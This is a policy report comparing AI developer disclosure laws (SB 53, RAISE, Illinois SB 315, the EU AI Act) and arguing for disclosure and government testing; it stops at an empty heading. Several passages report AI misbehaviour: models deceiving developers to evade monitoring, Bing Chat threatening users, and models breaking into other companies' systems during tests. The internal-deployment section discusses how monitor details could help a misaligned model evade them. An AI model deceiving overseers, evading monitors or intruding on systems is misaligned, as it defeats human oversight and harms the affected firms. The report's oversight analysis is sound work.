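# Disclosure duties and government testing in the oversight of AI developers

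## What regulators may now demand from AI developers

Governments oversee the companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly by requiring them to describe their own safety work. Lawmakers call these systems frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at the leading edge of the field, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. The European Union's duties for these companies began to apply only in August 2025, and California's, the first in any US state, in January 2026.

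These demands all respond to a gap in information. The developer knows how it trained a model, what its staff found when they tested it, which safeguards failed, and how the model behaves inside the company before anyone outside can use it. A regulator starts with almost none of this information. Officials can buy access to a finished model as any customer can, but they get it with its safeguards on and don't learn which test results worried the developer. They can't buy access to a model that the company uses only internally. California's legislators criticized this gap in the opening findings of their statute, which AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduces in full. They found that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

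Four methods can narrow the gap, and most laws combine them. Publication lets researchers, journalists and rival companies, as well as officials, look for flaws in the developer's account. Confidential filing sends the account only to a regulator, which suits material that would help a thief or a competitor. In direct government testing, public employees examine the model. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, do this under voluntary agreements with developers. In a private audit, an outside firm examines what the developer keeps from the public and reports on whether the developer does what it promised.

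Developers publish information or file it confidentially under disclosure duties, which are legal duties to state specified information. They choose the wording, run the underlying tests and decide, within limits, what to leave out. Testing and audit let outsiders examine the evidence themselves, but also give them access to very valuable secrets. The American law now in force relies almost entirely on disclosure.

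It had two predecessors, an executive order that was revoked and a bill that was vetoed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the government powers over industry, to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that state bills kept the high computing threshold. The vetoed bill, California's SB 1047, went beyond reporting. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*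 (2024), as it was formally called, passed both houses in August 2024. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency in June 2025, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a narrower bill based on that approach.

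### California's SB 53

That bill became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that SB 53 drops SB 1047's shutdown switch and prescribed testing regime, and extends the general deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence that later regulation would need.

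The act defines two tiers of developer and places most of its obligations on the higher tier. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

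Nearly every duty refers to catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes losses in share value and harm from information that was already public in much the same form. The law does not cover a model that misleads a million people about their health unless this leads to harm on that scale in one of these three ways.

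The central document is the safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute), which each large developer must write, publish on its website and comply with. The act lists ten topics for the framework to cover. They include the thresholds by which the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's own oversight. The act doesn't prescribe an answer on any of these topics, so the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough.

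Under the act, a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, so commitments that were once voluntary now carry a penalty. The act still allows a developer to loosen its framework, but within 30 days of any material change, the developer must publish the new version with a justification. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. They may include all this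 in the "model card" or "system card" that most of them already publish.

The transparency report is required only when a developer deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. For models that stay inside the company, the act relies on confidential filings. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The statute makes these summaries a separate submission, exempt from the state's public records law, although Gluck's chart describes them as part of the published transparency report. The duty covers only assessments that the developer has made, and their frequency and depth depend on the framework that the developer wrote.

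Incident reports are the part of SB 53 most likely to give regulators information they did not expect. Every frontier developer, regardless of size, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is short and covers the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, what happened in plain terms, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also file reports.

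The definition of an incident is narrower than these deadlines suggest. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

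Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. Under this wording, a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the world's best model, and the developer would not have to report the incident to California until someone was harmed. The gap has already mattered once, when SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving an AI system built by OpenAI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco outlet Mission Local.

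Regulators can also get information from employees, in words the company does not control. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical incidents for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to each person who uses it. The whistleblower rules define an incident slightly more broadly, so that theft of model weights counts if it leads to either property damage or injury.

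The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact their disclosures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not expressly empower the Office of Emergency Services to demand the full text.

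Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and send incident reports to the state, but the act sets no civil penalty if it does neither.

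### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted the same template, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds, and the same ten topics in the framework. Published summaries disagree about when each law takes effect, so those dates need checking.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that the legislature had yet to enact, so summaries from that winter describe a law that was not yet final. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, changes the date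 to 1 January 2027, as does the codified version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). As of December 2026, the act therefore does not yet bind anyone. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, so that a first violation can cost at most $1 million instead of $10 million and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

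New York's remaining requirements are stricter than those of California's SB 53 in a few places. A developer will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. New York defines an incident as California does, so the state will learn sooner about the same small class of events. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Unlike a safety licence, this condition requires only the filing and the fee, and the office has no say over whether the model is safe. The fine for failing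 to file is $1,000 a day.

The new office may matter more than any of these clauses because it can write rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident, where these would help safety and transparency. In California, an agency can only recommend new definitions for the legislature to adopt. Unlike SB 53, RAISE does not protect whistleblowers.

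Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) photographed the ceremony that day for Capitol News Illinois, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must have a disclosure statement on file, which they must renew every year. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no later date for the transparency report, the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk or the 72-hour incident report, so these requirements also start on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028, as does the duty to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state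 has imposed.

Throughout 2027, a large developer in Illinois must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This should do little harm in practice, since any company that meets the Illinois definition very probably has a Californian framework already. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that a developer's claims are easier to verify. It protects whistleblowers much as California does, and its penalties match New York's.

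### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

European law applies from a lower threshold and requires more. The EU AI Act of June 2024 places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and heavier duties on those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the basic duties, a provider must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, give that file to the AI Office (the European Commission's unit for these matters) on request, give usable information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content.

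The AI Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. Providers of such models must notify the Commission within two weeks. They must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Their other duties are to assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Unlike the American statutes, the AI Act directly requires providers to evaluate their models. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to state how it assesses risk and then follow the approach it stated.

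The Act gives little detail on how to do this. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more. Signing is voluntary. Following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must persuade the AI Office by other means. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk write a framework, as in California, but they send the full version to the AI Office, whereas California's frameworks are mainly for the public. Before releasing a model, they also send the AI Office a model report with their evaluation results and their reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. They publish summaries of these documents only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

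The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that vary with the harm, each running from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for an event that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure;
- five days for the theft of model weights or another serious breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

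In Europe, a company has five days to report a stolen model, even if no one is hurt. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* likens California's 24-hour rule to the EU's, but the EU's shortest deadline for general-purpose models is two days. The Code also lets a company send a first report with few details and add more as it learns them, which makes a short deadline easier to meet.

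CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026 and found that only the EU's adds societal dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. It concluded that the European regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover therefore risks a fine of €300 million, while California could ask for $1 million per violation. If the AI Office still has doubts after reading a provider's documents, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. No American regulator has that legal power under the three state acts.

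These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act's timetable delayed the power to impose fines for breaching them until 2 August 2026, and gives developers of models already on the market when the duties began until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What is in force in December 2026

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Begins 1 January 2027 | Begins 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
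| Model threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| For the public | Framework; transparency report with each release | Framework; transparency report with each release | Framework; transparency report with each release; redacted audit report | Summary of training content; some summaries of frameworks and model reports |
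| For the regulator alone | Summary of internal-use risk, quarterly | Summary of internal-use risk, quarterly | Summary of internal-use risk, quarterly | Full framework and model report; technical file on request |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
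| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Of the three American statutes, only California's is now in effect. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. By that date, California's Department of Technology must give its first advice on whether the legal definitions still cover the right models and companies. From then on, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

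The list of duties may soon grow or shrink. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State legislators opened their new session in December with AI bills, some on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). At the federal level, however, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a draft bill in Congress, not formally introduced, would suspend state rules on model development for three years. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

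## The case for disclosure duties

The people who shaped these laws chose disclosure because they thought nobody yet knew enough to write good safety rules. In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, for advice on how California should govern AI. Their group responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They took no side on any bill, but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". They reasoned that companies know the most about their own models, so the law should draw on that expertise, make companies publish what they do, and give outsiders ways to check it.

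### Evidence before rules

The argument starts from what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless rules, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late. In mid-2025 the evidence was solid for harms such as scams and biased outputs. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control it was growing but incomplete, and experts' guesses about when such harm might reach the scale of a whole society ranged from a few months to decades. A disclosure duty makes sense on either guess, because it gives officials some warning if the danger is months away and leaves companies with some unnecessary paperwork if it is decades away. The California Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 described the same dilemma to legislators. *California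 Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called the resulting law a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

Rules can also go out of date quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts how critics of SB 1047 feared that its fixed computing threshold would eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training. Developments within months of the veto gave the critics some support. Developers were getting large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering, which does not count toward a threshold on training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also shown with its R1 model that a given level of performance now took less computing power.

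SB 53 also has a computing threshold, so it could miss the same models. The threshold could also catch the wrong company, but its defenders can reply that this mistake is much smaller than banning a harmless product. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that a company wrongly covered by a disclosure duty just does some extra paperwork. This reply doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which escape either kind of rule.

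Casper and colleagues base their case on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty about the ingredient can be a reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They were responding partly to politicians and academics, including Newsom, whose calls for "evidence-based" policy they thought could become an excuse for delay. They argue that a government that wants evidence should start by requiring companies to produce it.

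Some people who distrust regulation also support disclosure duties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would similarly require companies to publish their safety frameworks and report on their testing instead of seeking government approval before they release a model, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

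Bommasani and colleagues also argue from history, mainly from industries that knew about a danger and did not disclose it. In 1954 cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they privately funded confirmed that smoking was harmful. The first American warning label, in 1966, carried a single mild line, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. The companies' own evidence emerged mainly through lawsuits, which the four largest settled in 1998 at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately between the 1960s and the 1980s but told the public that the science was unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to show how much damage can follow when only those who profit from a product know about its risks. They do not accuse AI companies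 of the same motives.

The tobacco case is also evidence against relying on disclosure alone. Cigarette makers kept misleading smokers after independent studies appeared, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is insufficient unless someone independent verifies what companies claim. American legislators have done much more to require disclosure than to require verification, since only Illinois will require an audit.

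In November 2026 Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-authors defended the approach again in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). By then AI models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, so some of the dangers that had divided experts in 2025 were no longer hypothetical. Singer and his co-authors still want companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, with government bodies checking the claims. But they treat SB 53 as a first step and expect California to need a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Among the contributors, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings.

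Ten days later, California had already proposed independent monitors of AI laboratories and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Advocates of disclosure had hoped for this sequence, with firmer rules following the evidence. It is much less clear that SB 53's filings supplied that evidence, since the law did not cover the 2026 hack that involved an OpenAI system.

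### What a disclosure duty is supposed to change

The most direct effect of disclosure duties is to let the state enforce developers' own safety commitments. Before SB 53, no AI law stopped a developer in California from announcing a safety policy and abandoning it when a rival pulled ahead. Now the Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Legislators could not have drafted such detailed technical commitments themselves, and the company can revise them as the technology changes.

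A developer that writes its own safety commitments can also weaken them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no American law requires a developer's practices to match the risks. A defender of SB 53 can reply that a company must now publish its reasons whenever it materially changes its framework, which at least makes it harder to retreat unnoticed. ARI does not think publicity is enough, and its blueprint (ARI, 2026) would keep the published frameworks but add federal minimum standards for them and independent assurance that developers meet those standards.

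A ban on false statements gives people a reason to believe what a developer publishes. Without it, a careless company can describe its safeguards in the same words as a careful one. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting to push companies to set up internal procedures for accurate reporting. But penalties deter less when false reports are unlikely to be discovered, and a regulator that never sees the underlying evidence has to wait for a whistleblower or an accident to expose them.

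Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. Because the state laws prescribe the same ten topics for every framework, a researcher or a bank choosing a supplier can see which developer sets the vaguest threshold for biological risk. Rivals can copy a better method, or come under pressure to match it. Insurers can charge a company with a weaker framework more, which Bommasani and colleagues suggest could push the market towards safety. Casper and colleagues would also let judges compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers after an accident, so that the most careful company in the industry would set the standard for the others. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 had given courts this power.

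Disclosure rewards careful companies, since sound practices that are public and independently verified should make them harder to sue. But outsiders can compare only what they can see and understand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many key details are confidential, often rightly, and take an expert to interpret. It concludes that users, investors and insurers need independent auditors to read the private material for them.

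For officials, the main benefit of disclosure is learning what to investigate. The California group published a draft of its report in March 2025 and a final version in June, which warned that the evidence on weapons risks had grown in between. Much of that evidence came from documents that companies had released voluntarily with their models. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning level for cyberattacks. These disclosures did not prove that anyone could build a weapon with the models, but they showed officials which models and abilities to examine first. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that a report of a new biological or cyber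 capability should lead national security experts to propose further evaluations.

### Why companies do not simply volunteer

Economists have reason to ask whether the law needs to require disclosure. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, companies will reveal what they know without being forced to. Suppose each company's product has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Buyers pay more for higher scores. A company can prove its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

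If all companies stay silent, buyers assume each has the average score, which is 50. Every company with a score above 50 then gains by disclosing it. Once those companies have disclosed, buyers know that the silent ones score below 50 and assume 25, so companies between 25 and 50 disclose as well. The average among the silent companies falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers assume that any silent company has that score.

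Small changes to the assumptions behind this result stop the process early. Suppose a company loses the equivalent of 10 points by proving its score, perhaps because the evidence would also help its competitors. A company with a score of 20 is then left with 10 if it discloses. If every company below 20 stays silent, buyers assume that the silent companies average 10, so this company gains nothing by disclosing. Companies with lower scores would lose by disclosing, so the worst fifth of the market stays hidden.

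Companies' ignorance about their own products has a larger effect. Suppose that disclosure is free, but a quarter of companies have never tested their product and buyers cannot tell which ones. A company with a bad result can then stay silent and pass as untested. Companies that tested and scored below 33 will do this, because the average score of the silent group is about 33. Half of that group tested and scored about 17 on average, and the other half is untested and averages 50. Buyers can no longer assume the worst about a silent company, because it may not have tested its product.

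Three further assumptions matter for AI. Companies must be unable to lie, buyers must notice when information is missing and think worse of the company for it, and buyers must care about the quality in question. The last assumption is doubtful for catastrophic risk. A business that buys an AI coding assistant benefits from its speed, but the victims of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would mostly be other people. The business has little reason to pay less for a model whose maker says nothing about such dangers, so the maker has little reason to disclose them.

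Companies do stay silent about problems with their systems. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. Other developers could have learned from such a report.

A disclosure duty can make up for several of these failures. It replaces the market penalty for silence with a legal one, and the ban on false statements meets the condition that companies cannot lie. It does less about ignorance, because a company that must disclose only the tests it has run can avoid bad news by not testing. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Companies already have a motive to keep dangers out of their records. Casper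 and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a design flaw, an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. They therefore want the law to require developers to assess and document risks as well as publish the results. The EU AI Act requires such assessments for the riskiest models, but SB 53 does not.

### How much to disclose, and to whom

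Even committed supporters of disclosure do not want everything published, because some information would help thieves or competitors. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed solving this by sending different information to different readers. They wrote their proposal before any of the state laws existed, while President Biden's reporting order was still in force.

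Under the scheme, only governments would receive information about development and deployment, such as the computing power, data and methods behind current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards, including test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, and reports of incidents and near misses. For example, only the government would see the list of biological data in the training set, but other developers and independent experts would also learn whether the model could help someone make a pathogen more easily than existing tools could.

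Developers would receive their rivals' safety information only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to take part and stops others from benefiting for free. Kolt and colleagues would also remove company names from some of the reports that go to rivals and experts, while the government would know who filed them. To make candour less risky, they suggest safe harbours, which are legal protections against liability arising from taking part in the reporting. But if a company could not face liability for what it reports, its victims might lose some of their evidence or claims.

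The hardest case is a model that its developer uses internally, because no customer or outside researcher can observe that use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use but specify little about their contents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that such a summary could answer. Its definition of internal deployment covers any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, writing training code or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. The questions fall into four categories.

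**Capabilities.** Charnock and colleagues would ask companies how their internal models relate to public ones, how the internal models score on tests of AI research and software engineering, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models these models use. The answers show how far a company is ahead of what outsiders can see and how fast it is automating its own research. If an internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can also infer something about its safety training. But disclosure could speed up the race if rivals learn about a new model long before its release, or see a company shift computing power to internal research and rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving details about model families to regulators first and to the public after a short delay, and publishing computing figures only in rough or normalised form. Figures that can't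 be blurred enough should go into a confidential filing.

**Usage.** The company would report what its models do, how long they work without human steering (seconds, hours or days), and how many of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. A regulator could use this to judge how far an error could spread before anyone noticed. A model that writes most of the training code for its successor, with little review, could pass on a flaw or sabotage. But the same details reveal how the company works, and a low rate of human review would bring bad press. The public version could therefore mention coding help or synthetic data in general terms, while the regulator learns which training systems the models touch. Charnock and colleagues accept that this confidentiality cannot stop the regulator itself from being alarmed.

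**Safety mitigations.** A developer would list the systems that monitor its internal models, say whether it had tested if a model could evade them, and give the model's scores on tests of misaligned behaviour. Outside experts can use such details to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This category also has the clearest case for secrecy, since a description of a monitor can help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around it. Charnock and colleagues would have developers publish more about alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, because those details seldom expose a specific weakness. Developers would share the details of monitors and filters only with regulators and trusted third parties.

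**Governance.** The last set of questions covers which uses the company forbids, who can use the internal models, how staff raise concerns, and how the company plans to respond to alarming behaviour. The answers let outsiders judge whether it has thought about an employee misusing a powerful model, or about a model gaining unsupervised access to the company's computing clusters. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. Access lists and audit findings are better suited to a confidential filing, because publishing them could lead a company to examine itself less closely to avoid embarrassment. A company that sees its rivals' weaker rules may also decide that its own are good enough, rather than competing to improve them as supporters of publication hope.

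If a company can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what share of the changes to its training systems humans review. They want a report at least every 90 days, and sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to a section in the document that accompanies each release, because a company can use a model heavily for months without releasing anything.

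All these schemes move the most revealing material into confidential filings, so researchers, buyers and insurers can't compare it. This drawback gets little attention in the proposals. Confidential filing keeps the threat of punishment and still helps regulators, but it loses most of the pressure from outsiders that disclosure is supposed to create. Much then depends on the office that receives the filings. Kolt and colleagues say that it must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it, and stay independent of the companies. A state may struggle to build such an office alone. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. ARI proposes giving the federal government regular, confidential information about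 internal models and the automation of AI research.

Even a regulator that reads every filing carefully depends on the developer's honesty. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them, but they acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. They point to a more recent exercise in which METR assessed the risks directly, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the strongest models they were using internally.

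## The case for direct government testing

A regulator that doubts a developer's account of a model can ask for the model itself and have public employees test it. By late 2026 this idea had support from people who agree on little else about AI. The Trump administration, which objects to most regulation of the industry, had set up a voluntary testing scheme. ARI, which wants far more regulation, had proposed compulsory examination in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Even OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the government's testers more money, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

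### What a developer's own tests can miss

A developer has reasons to test its own models lightly. Thorough tests take staff and computing power, and a bad result can delay a release or oblige the company, under its own framework, to add safeguards. Even without cheating, it can get a reassuring result through ordinary choices about how to run the test. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in one attempt out of ten. A tester who lets it try once will record a failure nine times out of ten. With ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and with thirty it is about 96 percent. A real attacker would keep trying. Better tools, more time or extra training for the task can also raise the score. Testers call this work elicitation, and a company that tests its own model decides how much of it to do.

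Selective reporting is even easier, because a company can describe its reassuring results at length, give the worrying ones a sentence, and write nothing false. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to US Senate leaders that companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They asked Congress to require independent evaluation, since companies decide what to reveal when disclosure is voluntary.

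The companies can answer that much of what the public knows about such incidents came from them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that Meta had become the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models broke into another company's systems during a safety test. These disclosures are some evidence of candour, but outsiders cannot find out how many incidents a company kept to itself. A tester with access to the model would at least know how it behaves.

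Governments also know things about weapons that they can't share with a company. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear device, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and much of that is secret. Someone without a security clearance may not recognise the dangerous sentence in a long answer. Publishing a good test would also reveal some of the secret information. In November 2024 the US government brought its specialists together in a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the National Security Agency, which does electronic spying and protects military networks, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies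 were taking part. The government's advantage is probably largest for nuclear weapons. It is smaller in cybersecurity, where private companies employ many of the best specialists.

Government testing might also reduce companies' paperwork. To persuade a regulator in writing that a model can't help an amateur grow a pathogen, a developer has to describe its tests, defend their design, report the results and answer follow-up questions, then repeat the process in another format for the next jurisdiction. A government team with access to the model can test this directly, and other governments could accept its findings. So far this benefit is hypothetical. SB 53 still requires a developer's framework and transparency report even if federal officials have tested the model, and ARI's plan would add examinations without replacing the documents.

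### How a government test works

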